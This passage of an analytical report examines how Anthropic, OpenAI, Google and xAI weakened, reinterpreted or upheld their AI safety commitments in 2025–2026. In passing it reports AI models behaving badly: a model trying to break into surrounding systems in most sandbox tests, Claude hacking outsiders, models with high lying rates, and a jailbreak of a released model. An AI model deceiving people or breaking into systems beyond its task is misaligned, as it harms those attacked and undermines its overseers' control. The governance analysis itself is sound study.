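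The declaration is only weak support for Karnofsky, because Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February. In August, before the declaration, Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of 2 that the threshold requires. METR, which saw the full version of the report, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. So Anthropic's assessment fell just short of the threshold even though no pause was at stake. But outsiders knew this because METR was free to publish its disagreement, which counts in favour of the new system.

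According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown after a declaration like the one in November, unless Anthropic invoked its exception. Under the new policy, the company said it was "evaluating the implications". Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models before the end of the month.

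### Broken promise or honest correction?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite and then warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and invoked the exception when the time came, or withdrawn it and explained why. They preferred the last option because invoking the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even if it was not. They had also never thought it likely that the company would pause.

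They approved of the change but expected it to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. They feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. xAI removed its numerical limits four months later without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's example influenced the decision.

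Mowshowitz agreed that openly withdrawing the promise was better than quietly breaking it, but he objected that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz argued that the company gained support and recruits from this impression and did nothing to correct it.

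Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions. Hubinger said after the rewrite that he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. This defence is weak because all twelve companies in METR's comparison reserved the right to change their frameworks. If that right makes a promise provisional, none of them has promised anything. Karnofsky was more candid, writing that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

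Habryka's position is the most persuasive in the dispute. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Breaking a promise does harm even when keeping it would have been worse. Mowshowitz expected governments and other laboratories to find Anthropic harder to trust, and he said he would give its new commitments less weight.

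Some people asked why the company did not wait. Karnofsky replied, reasonably, that a change at the last possible moment, with a dangerous model ready for release, would have sent a much worse signal. He added that this moment might not be far off, and nine months later Anthropic declared the research threshold met.

### The separate document for California

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under laws such as California's SB 53. In early 2026, GovAI described the framework as recently published. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the worst risks, and the policy does not use SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk".

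Having two documents makes practical sense, since a law may require details that would clutter a policy about extreme dangers. But the compliance framework needs to contain only what the law requires, and SB 53 does not require a promise to pause. Once Anthropic had a separate compliance framework, it could remove the pause commitment from its policy without amending the text that California can enforce.

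Some of the new disclosures overlap with legal duties. GovAI notes that the Risk Reports resemble the quarterly assessments that developers must give California's authorities. The voluntary reports at least let the public read similar information.

### Testing the collective-action argument

Anthropic's central reason could be a true description of the race, a defence of necessity, an appeal to higher loyalties, or more than one of these.

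The race explanation predicts that companies weaken their safeguards after rivals catch up. But Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and in April Mowshowitz thought the company was arguably in the lead. The rival launches of February 2026 cannot have inspired the change, because Karnofsky had proposed it a year earlier. The explanation also predicts that companies in a race will welcome rules that bind everyone, and this fits the evidence better. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A clearer test would come if Anthropic gained a comfortable lead with a highly capable model. It has promised to delay in that case, and should find that promise easy to keep if it cut back its safeguards only because of its rivals.

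The defence that every alternative was worse or impossible fits part of the case. Nobody has shown how a single company could reach SL5. But Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic could have drafted the new policy and held it back until it needed the exception, and that this would not "obviously" have been the wrong call. Necessity also does not explain why the company abolished the lower research threshold, whose main requirement it could evidently meet, or why it dropped its promise to delete model weights without mentioning this in the announcement. The best evidence would be estimates that Anthropic's security engineers made before February 2025. If they thought the company could achieve ASL-4 with painful but bearable sacrifices, then it chose not to make those sacrifices and described the standard as impossible to meet.

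An appeal to higher loyalties usually puts a small group ahead of society. Anthropic claims to be acting for society, arguing that companies that fell behind would "lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". But this duty requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, where it also makes its money. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's reason would be more credible if it sometimes required the company to stop. Karnofsky says he has a private document describing the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. Releasing a dated copy would let outsiders check whether the company paused when those circumstances arose.

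Neutralization theory fits Karnofsky poorly because he does not accept the rule that Anthropic dropped. He said he was not sad about the change and was "affirmatively excited" about the new policy. He described the revision as a "very long and effortful process", which suggests that he had to win over colleagues who felt differently.

Those colleagues' messages from 2025 are the better test, particularly messages from the employees who had told Habryka that they were ready to pause. If they neutralized the promise, they should have written that they still believed in it but that careless rivals had created an exception. If they honestly changed their minds, they should have written that the promise was a mistake. The little they have said in public suggests an honest change of mind. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote after the rewrite that the company had "misjudged what the environment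 would look like".

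## Cases in which a company bore the cost of a safety decision

Because every case so far ended in erosion, anything the cases share can easily be mistaken for a cause. The companies all faced rivals, wrote their own rules and had a ready excuse, but the same may be equally true of companies that keep a safeguard that costs them money.

Suppose AI companies decide 100 times whether to keep a costly safeguard and drop it 20 times, and that 80 of the 100 decisions come shortly after a rival launches a model. If launches make no difference, about 16 of the 20 decisions to drop the safeguard will still follow one, and an investigator who studies only those 20 may well blame competition. The investigator could correct the mistake by also studying the 80 decisions to keep the safeguard, because 64 of them, also 80%, followed a launch. If only 40 of them had, competition would look like a real cause,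 because companies would have dropped the safeguard in 29% of the decisions after a launch and 9% of the others.

Nobody has a full list of such decisions. Companies publicize their sacrifices, but there is little public record when staff quietly hold back a model for another month of tests. Three of the four cases below come from one company, Anthropic. The four cases can show that safety commitments do not always erode when a company is under pressure or has a ready excuse, but not how often companies hold firm.

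### Anthropic holds back its Mythos models

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it withdrew its pause commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not make such models generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

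The two promises to delay that survived the February rewrite did not cover this situation, because both apply to models that greatly speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presents the delay as Anthropic's own choice, writing that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He is not a neutral judge, and Constantin reports no figure for lost sales. But the lead was probably real, at least over Chinese companies. Anthropic did not say until October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

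The delay also brought publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, placed Anthropic's warnings somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution.

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, to the public. Within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, and on 12 June Anthropic shut off access to both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Masnick reports that a jailbreak triggered the order and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The government was reacting to the release, not the delay, but four months of caution had not protected Anthropic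 from having to shut off its models.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. In refusing, the company upheld its own limits on how its models could be used. These limits were separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy and narrower than its earlier ban on military work.

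Google's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, gives an idea of the money at stake. Antagonizing the government could cost more than that. A few months later the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, though the reason it gave was different.

Anthropic had a respectable excuse for giving in. Amodei wrote later in the year that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Google's leaders had used a similar argument when they dropped their weapons pledge. Anthropic could also expect a competitor to accept the terms, since xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. In a simple race, one would therefore expect Anthropic to give in.

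The refusal may have brought benefits that a simple model of competition as a race leaves out. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. If he is right, easier recruitment can offset part of what a company loses by refusing. He offers no figures, and he was describing recruitment in general, not the dispute with the Pentagon.

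Anthropic had trouble finding out whether the military respected its limits. Interviewers later pressed Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its limits.

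### OpenAI pauses training before it rates Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI held back a large training run while it investigated how well Astra, a forthcoming model, could hack. The dates do not support the idea that this was the framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level taking effect.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
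| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |

The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The attack came first, and OpenAI says Astra had no part in it.

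A prior commitment required part of OpenAI's response. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI slowed down when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had already put new safeguards in place and restarted the run. A company could abuse that order by delaying a rating until it was ready to continue, but OpenAI lost time by slowing down before it had confirmed the rating.

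Work on Astra never stopped completely. OpenAI continued smaller runs under stricter controls, and the large run it held back longest was for future versions of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money they had cost. It did estimate that monitoring uses about 20 units of computing power for every 100 that the monitored models use. Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and it warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

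OpenAI's tests suggest that the safeguards improved. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised by jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers of protection would still need to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

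The framework leaves such decisions to OpenAI's leadership, and the company has not said in its posts who argued for the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Still, the company had reason to expect trouble if it did nothing, because the government had placed restrictions on its Sol model similar to those on Fable 5, according to the Future of Life Institute.

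OpenAI may have made a comparable decision in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Nathan Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

Critics questioned whether Anthropic's sacrifices outweighed its contribution to the race. In October, somebody leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, Encode's chief strategy officer, wrote on 19 October that the company's response to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied at length on X two days later.

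Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists Calvin's nine charges and summarizes the reply.

| Calvin's charges | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
| Dropping the commitment to slow or stop alone; creating a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Necessary for flexibility |
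| A letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, blaming misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

The three mistakes Amodei conceded were all things Anthropic had said or proposed. He conceded none about its chips, computing power or pause commitment, where changing course would have cost far more. Two of the three also resemble neutralizations. The letter's appeal to a technical fault resembles a denial of responsibility, and the remark about second place presents staying ahead as a duty.

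In his defence, Amodei listed nine acts from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He cited the Mythos delay, the clash with the Pentagon, support for SB 53 and for controls on exports to China, and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He also cited Anthropic's biological safeguards, which competitors sometimes mention in sales pitches against Anthropic, an essay on AI policy, detailed safety reports, and a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

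These acts differ a lot in cost. Giving away stock and turning down customers are plainly expensive, while writing an essay costs little. Supporting export controls may have helped the business, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every act. Mowshowitz accepted that the acts had cost Anthropic a substantial amount overall, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had left it little choice, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

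Calvin chose nine examples of Anthropic putting growth first, and Amodei chose nine of it putting safety first, so neither list is a fair sample of the company's decisions. Amodei's claim that his examples "far outweigh" Calvin's is therefore a judgment about how much the examples matter, and people who disagree about the danger of racing will disagree about how much they matter.

### Anthropic delays its next model

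On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision.

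Amodei called Anthropic's recent safety steps "voluntary and unilateral". The company had just declared that its AI research threshold had been crossed, but its two remaining promises to delay do not cover a close race against a careless rival. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen to do some of what its old pause commitment would have required.

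Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a week's delay now means more lost progress than it did then. The staffing changes may set the company back more than the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

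Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, though it is better evidence that they did not consider it a serious loss. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait.

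Critics had been pressuring the company for weeks. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei had added to the pressure himself in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Continuing at full speed after that would have been embarrassing.

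The six-week delay did not satisfy everyone who wanted a slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay announcing it a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is short by that standard, even if it matters a lot to a company in a race.

### What differed from the erosion cases

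Four differences might explain why the companies held back in these cases: a written rule for when to do so, a visible danger, a lead over rivals, and outside pressure to be careful.

| Case | Written trigger | Visible danger | Lead over rivals | Outside pressure for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | No | Yes | Several months, by Amodei's estimate | Unclear |
| Pentagon terms | Existing limits on use | No | Unclear | No, the government wanted fewer limits |
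| Astra | Yes, for part of the slowdown | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Pretraining delay | Apparently not | No incident, according to Amodei | Small | Yes |

In the erosion cases, a written trigger was not enough to make the company keep its commitment. xAI released models that exceeded its own numerical limit. In February OpenAI read its misalignment rule as not covering GPT-5.3-Codex, yet in August it applied the same framework to Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical. These two decisions are the most useful comparison available because they involve the same company and the same document. Between them, OpenAI's models attacked another company and the government began to restrict powerful models. Either event could explain the change, as could the higher danger level at issue in August.

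Hacking is also easier to demonstrate than most of the dangers in safety frameworks. Testers can run an attack and see whether it works, whereas Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results. It is harder for a manager to deny the danger when the model has just broken into a real browser. In the erosion cases, the danger was usually harder to see. OpenAI's staff expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and xAI could argue that a high rate of lying did not matter much in a coding model.

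The Mythos delay fits the race explanation, which predicts that a company with a comfortable lead will keep its safeguards. The pretraining delay fits less well because, by Amodei's account, the race was close. Outside pressure could still explain that delay within a race by changing the payoff of each choice. In the earlier race game, a company gains 1 by relaxing a safeguard. If relaxing it would also lead to a government suspension or a loss of trust that lowers its payoff by more than 1, the company does better to keep the safeguard, even if its managers care only about money.

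The Pentagon case is the hardest to explain in these terms. Anthropic had no dangerous test result to cite, competitors were ready to take its place, and the government was pushing it to relax its limits. Its leaders may simply have believed in those limits, or they may have expected the refusal to help with recruitment and reputation. Internal messages from early 2026 could help distinguish these explanations. If managers considered and rejected the argument that a less careful company would take the contract, they resisted a readily available excuse. If they mostly discussed how the refusal would look to recruits and customers, it may have been a commercial decision as well.

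## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The case studies cover four companies, and critics had already singled out most of the erosion cases as failures. Wider surveys give some idea of whether the same things happen at other companies.

### How typical the cases are

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the summer edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Three companies failed, including xAI.

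The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or voided a pledge to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. All four companies moved in the same direction, but their changes differed in kind and extent. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. OpenAI still promises to halt development at its Critical level, and critics of its framework objected to the competitor clause.

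The reviewers relied mainly on what companies publish, could not verify it, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Some of the evidence was out of date. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI on the company's August 2025 framework, which xAI had rewritten in December. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, claims on the institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the case studies support, since Anthropic had just held back its Mythos models for months.

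An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 signatories on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions such as whether a company reports its safety tests. The scores were based only on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. xAI was not scored because it had not signed the commitments.

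These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had never agreed to publish proof of what they did, apart from the public reports they promised. Some also got credit for watermarking audio and images although their models produced neither. Because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, OpenAI scored highest for a period in which it disbanded its Superalignment team and rushed the tests of GPT-4o. It did lose the point for empowering its safety teams.

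*Silent Revision* measures change in the texts systematically, which neither project did, by tracing individual commitments through 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI alone, the share is 78%. But the seven companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as strengthening, the share falls to 48% for all seven companies and 56% for the four. Claude models helped to classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

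Loosening existing promises while adding new ones therefore seems normal in the industry. Nobody has similarly counted how often companies miss deadlines or ignore a rule, so cases like the rushed tests of GPT-4o could be typical or exceptional.

### The cases side by side

In this table, "dated pressure" means an event that made the commitment harder to keep at that moment. In the last four cases, the company held back, and the justification is its reason for doing so.

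| Case | Kind of erosion | Dated pressure | Opportunity | Stated justification | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing power, 2023–24 | Ignoring, on the strictest reading | None known | Managers decided; the team's main advocate had gone | The 20% covers the whole company | After | About six anonymous sources |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo review, 2023 | Possible ignoring | None known | Directors depended on Altman for information | Lawyers had exempted the model | Before | Sworn testimony about the remark, not about a skipped review |
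| OpenAI: GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Rushed, arguably no breach | Google event the next day | Executives set the date | The tests were sufficient | After | Anonymous insiders; system card |
| OpenAI: shorter tests, 2025 | Rushed, no written minimum | Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks earlier | Executives set the schedule | Automation saves time | After | Anonymous testers; company replies |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Rereading | Rival launch the same day | Leaders could overrule their advisers, who agreed | The wording was ambiguous | Day of release | Framework and system card |
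| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025 | Delaying | None specific | No body clearly able to stop the release | The release was experimental | Nine days after | Dated documents; interview |
| Google: weapons pledge, 2025 | Changing | None specific | Google could act alone | Democracies should lead in AI | With the change | Official post |
| Google: Deep Think, 2026 | Delaying or ignoring | Rival took the lead a week earlier | No body clearly able to stop the release | Earlier tests still applied | After | Dated documents, but no test dates |
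| xAI: late framework, 2025 | Delaying | None known | No oversight body named | None | – | Dated documents |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Ignoring | None known | No oversight body named | Lying matters less in a coding model | Two days before the announcement | Model card |
| xAI: Grok 4 Fast, 2025 | Ignoring | None known | No oversight body named | None | – | Model card |
| xAI: honesty limit, 2026 | Changing | None known | No outside consent needed | None | – | Framework texts |
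| Anthropic: security footnote, 2025 | Changing | Its own launch eight days later | Board approves changes | Jailbreaks are likelier than theft | Before the launch | Policy texts; Karnofsky |
| Anthropic: pause commitment, 2026 | Changing | None yet, by its own account | Board approves changes | One company cannot keep risk low; design flaws | A year before, by Karnofsky's account | Policy texts; named employee |
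| Anthropic: Mythos, 2026 | Held back | None known | Leaders could have released it | Danger of hacking | At the time | Press; Amodei |
| Anthropic: Pentagon terms, 2026 | Held back | Loss of the contract | Leaders could have accepted | Autonomous weapons, surveillance | At the time | Press; Amodei |
| OpenAI: Astra, 2026 | Held back | None specific | Leaders could have continued, within limits | Possible Critical hacking ability | Before the rating | Company posts |
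| Anthropic: training delay, 2026 | Held back | None specific | Leaders could have continued | Security and alignment | With the announcement | Amodei |

### Does pressure explain the differences?

Five of the 14 erosion cases (36%) have a dated source of pressure, compared with one of the four cases (25%) in which a company held back. The difference doesn't mean much, because one more case of a company holding back under dated pressure would reverse the order.

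In all five erosion cases where the pressure is dated, the company was about to release a model or had just released one. It tested less, reported later or settled for a less demanding rule, and in most cases this saved time or avoided a delay. Pressure therefore explains shortcuts around a launch fairly well. It explains much less about why OpenAI's managers refused requests for computing power for months, or about Google's pledge on weapons.

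Competitive pressure also doesn't explain how the companies rank. On the White House commitments, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored 74% on average, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. If racing at the frontier were the main reason for neglecting commitments, the forum's members should have done worse. Their high scores don't prove that competition is harmless, because the members are mostly large companies under close scrutiny and the forum publishes guidance partly to help with voluntary commitments. But something other than pressure must account for much of the gap.

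In its strict form, the fraud triangle requires pressure to be present whenever a commitment erodes. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment and xAI's removal of its honesty limit count against it, because neither rule was delaying a model yet. The theory could cover both cases by counting pressure the companies expected later, but every frontier developer expects such pressure, so it couldn't then explain why some companies give way and others don't.

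### Does it matter who can stop a decision?

All four companies can rewrite their own rules, so what matters is whether somebody likely to object could block the decision.

The companies' written provisions for risk governance differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic's at 49%, OpenAI's at 35%, xAI's at 16% and Google DeepMind's at 12%. Google's framework once named three internal councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but version 3.0 replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's August 2025 framework did not specify who makes release decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust on risk reports, but the institute found it unclear whether the Trust can veto the decisions that follow from them.

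Better governance did not prevent erosion, since Anthropic has the highest score and withdrew the most ambitious promise. But it may have affected how commitments eroded. xAI released models that exceeded its own published limit and did not mention the limit. OpenAI's advisory group agreed with the company's narrow reading of the misalignment rule. Anthropic amended its policy through the board and explained the change at length. When several people have to approve a decision, changing or reinterpreting a rule may be easier than breaking it. Four companies are too few to establish this, and Anthropic's review of its first year also found small breaches.

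The same leaders had much the same freedom when they held back as when they did not. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its advisers in August 2026, when it slowed work on Astra, just as it could in February. Opportunity is therefore better seen as a background condition than a trigger. The Superalignment team comes closest to being an exception, because its shortage of computing power reportedly got worse once Sutskever was no longer there to argue for the team.

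Outside checks have varied too little across the cases to test whether they limit erosion. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to such policies. *Silent Revision* found that weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before that date and 72% afterwards, a small drop that could easily be chance.

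### Which excuses recur?

The companies' most common justification is that the rule does not apply to the case at hand. OpenAI said this about GPT-5.3-Codex, Google said it about an "experimental" model, and Altman, according to Murati, said it about GPT-4 Turbo. Google made a similar claim when it said that older tests covered Deep Think. The companies also often point to rivals or a larger cause, as Anthropic did over the pause, Google over weapons, and OpenAI in its competitor clause.

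Companies' justifications varied with how their commitments eroded. Those that left a rule in place mostly claimed that they had met it or that it did not apply, while those that openly rewrote one tended to blame circumstances. This fits Kaptein and van Helvoort's expectation that offenders prefer arguments that concede as little as possible, because a company that claims an exception admits no breach. But the pattern could also arise simply because an exception is only useful while the rule still exists.

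Some of the companies' promises resemble postponement, another neutralization technique, in which an offender puts off moral concern until later. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which looks for neutralizations in AI models' answers, describes this technique. Google called its missing safety report "forthcoming", xAI promised a finished framework within three months, and OpenAI said it would clarify its misalignment rule in a future version. A promise to do work later is often just a schedule, but it looks more like an excuse when the date passes without explanation, as xAI's did.

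Attacks on critics are rare. The companies usually answered safety complaints by defending what they had done, though OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Private messages might contain more attacks, because lawyers and press officers have good reason to keep accusations out of public statements. Denial of the victim does not appear in these cases, perhaps because the possible victims of an AI catastrophe are so abstract that managers never need to deny them.

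### Did any excuse come before the decision?

Several of the justifications may have come before the releases they defended. Altman's remark about the lawyers is the clearest example, if Murati's testimony is accurate, though nobody knows whether he believed it. OpenAI must have drafted its argument about ambiguous wording before it published the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, but no dated draft is public. xAI made its remark about coding models before it announced Grok Code Fast 1, but people were already using a version of the model.

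Google had argued nine months before it updated Deep Think that old tests could cover a new version, though it is unclear whether the managers who approved the update relied on that argument. Karnofsky also made his case against the pause commitment early, but he did not accept the rule, so he had nothing to neutralize.

No case is known to meet both of neutralization theory's conditions, acceptance of the rule and an excuse that came before the breach. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because OpenAI is the only one of the four companies that has had to answer extensive questions about these matters under oath. The clearest early justification came out in that testimony, and similar evidence from Google or xAI might reveal more early justifications.

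For now, neutralization is a reasonable but unproven explanation of OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's use of "experimental". Nothing on the public record supports it for Grok 4 Fast.

### How well do the rival explanations fit?

The race explains the launch-related cases best, and it also fits what executives say about pauses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms that everyone could verify. Companies in the race game described earlier would set the same conditions.

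Competitive pressure explains two facts less well. First, OpenAI slowed down in August and Anthropic delayed training in November without waiting for rivals. Second, the institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offered reassuring messages that did not match their companies' positions on legislation, although companies trapped in a race should welcome laws that bind everybody. OpenAI's later request for stricter rules in California is an exception.

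If companies revised their rules honestly, we would expect them to tighten rules about as readily as they loosen them, and to describe both kinds of change with equal care. Google's framework revision of April 2026 met the first expectation, strengthening ten existing commitments and weakening six by the count in *Silent Revision*. It did badly on the second, because Google's own account clearly identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments but none of the six weakened ones.

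Other companies show a milder version of this. Among revisions that came with an explanation, the companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%, if a vague mention of the general subject counts as identifying the change. Companies therefore tend to acknowledge that an area has changed without saying which promise they weakened. Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause commitment is the best example of honest revision, because the company announced it and Karnofsky had argued for it long before, but honest revision does not explain the industry's overall pattern.

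Vague wording is a problem in the White House commitments. When two researchers independently answered the 480 questions for Wang and colleagues, they agreed on 76%. Two people guessing at random, with the same overall rate of yes answers, would have agreed on about half. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, though uneven company documents also contributed. A company could therefore sincerely believe it had kept a promise that a neutral reader thought it had broken.

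xAI's honesty limit was a number, so vague wording cannot explain xAI's breaches. In several cases, the rules were more precise at first and became vague later. OpenAI and xAI replaced fixed limits with their own judgment, and Google deleted the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI research. A company that makes a precise rule vague has less need to break it. Anthropic did the opposite in February 2026, when it made its upper threshold for AI research more precise.

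The normalization of deviance fits only one case at all well, OpenAI's shrinking test times. *Silent Revision* considers Diane Vaughan's related idea that specialised staff can each see part of what an organization is doing while nobody sees the whole. This could explain why companies leave details out of their accounts of a revision, but not why they leave out weakenings more often than other changes. The study suggests that Meyer and Rowan's account of rules that organizations adopt for outsiders explains this pattern better.

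### Is it deviance to rewrite your own rule?

A parliament that raises a speed limit has not broken the limit. By the same reasoning, a company that openly amends its own framework has not broken a rule, and theories about why people break rules explain little about the change. Anthropic's pause commitment and Google's weapons pledge would then not belong in the comparison.

Weakening a safety rule can serve the same purpose as making an excuse for breaking it, and can do so more thoroughly. An excuse covers one act and may be rejected, while a weaker rule covers every later act without anyone having to feel that they broke it. Since June 2026, for example, xAI could release a model that lies on 70% of the MASK questions without exceeding any numerical limit in its framework. The AI Safety Index's reviewers criticized this kind of change as a "moving goalpost".

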